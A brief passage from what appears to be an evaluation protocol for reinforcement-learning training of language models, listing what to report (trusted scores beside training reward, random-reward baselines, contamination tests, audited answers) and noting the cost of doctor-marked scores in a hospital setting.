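| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, final and best checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@k, and variation between seeds |
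| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-reward baselines, recent benchmarks, a contamination test, and results by problem and category |
| Label-free rewards | The share of correct rewards as well as the share of correct majority labels |
| Data | Audited reference answers, and published verdicts and code |

The protocol does not specify sample sizes or pass marks. The "trusted score" is hard to obtain outside mathematics, and the hospital would have to pay doctors to produce it. If they can mark only a few hundred responses, it is best to spread the marking over the whole run and reserve enough for the final test.
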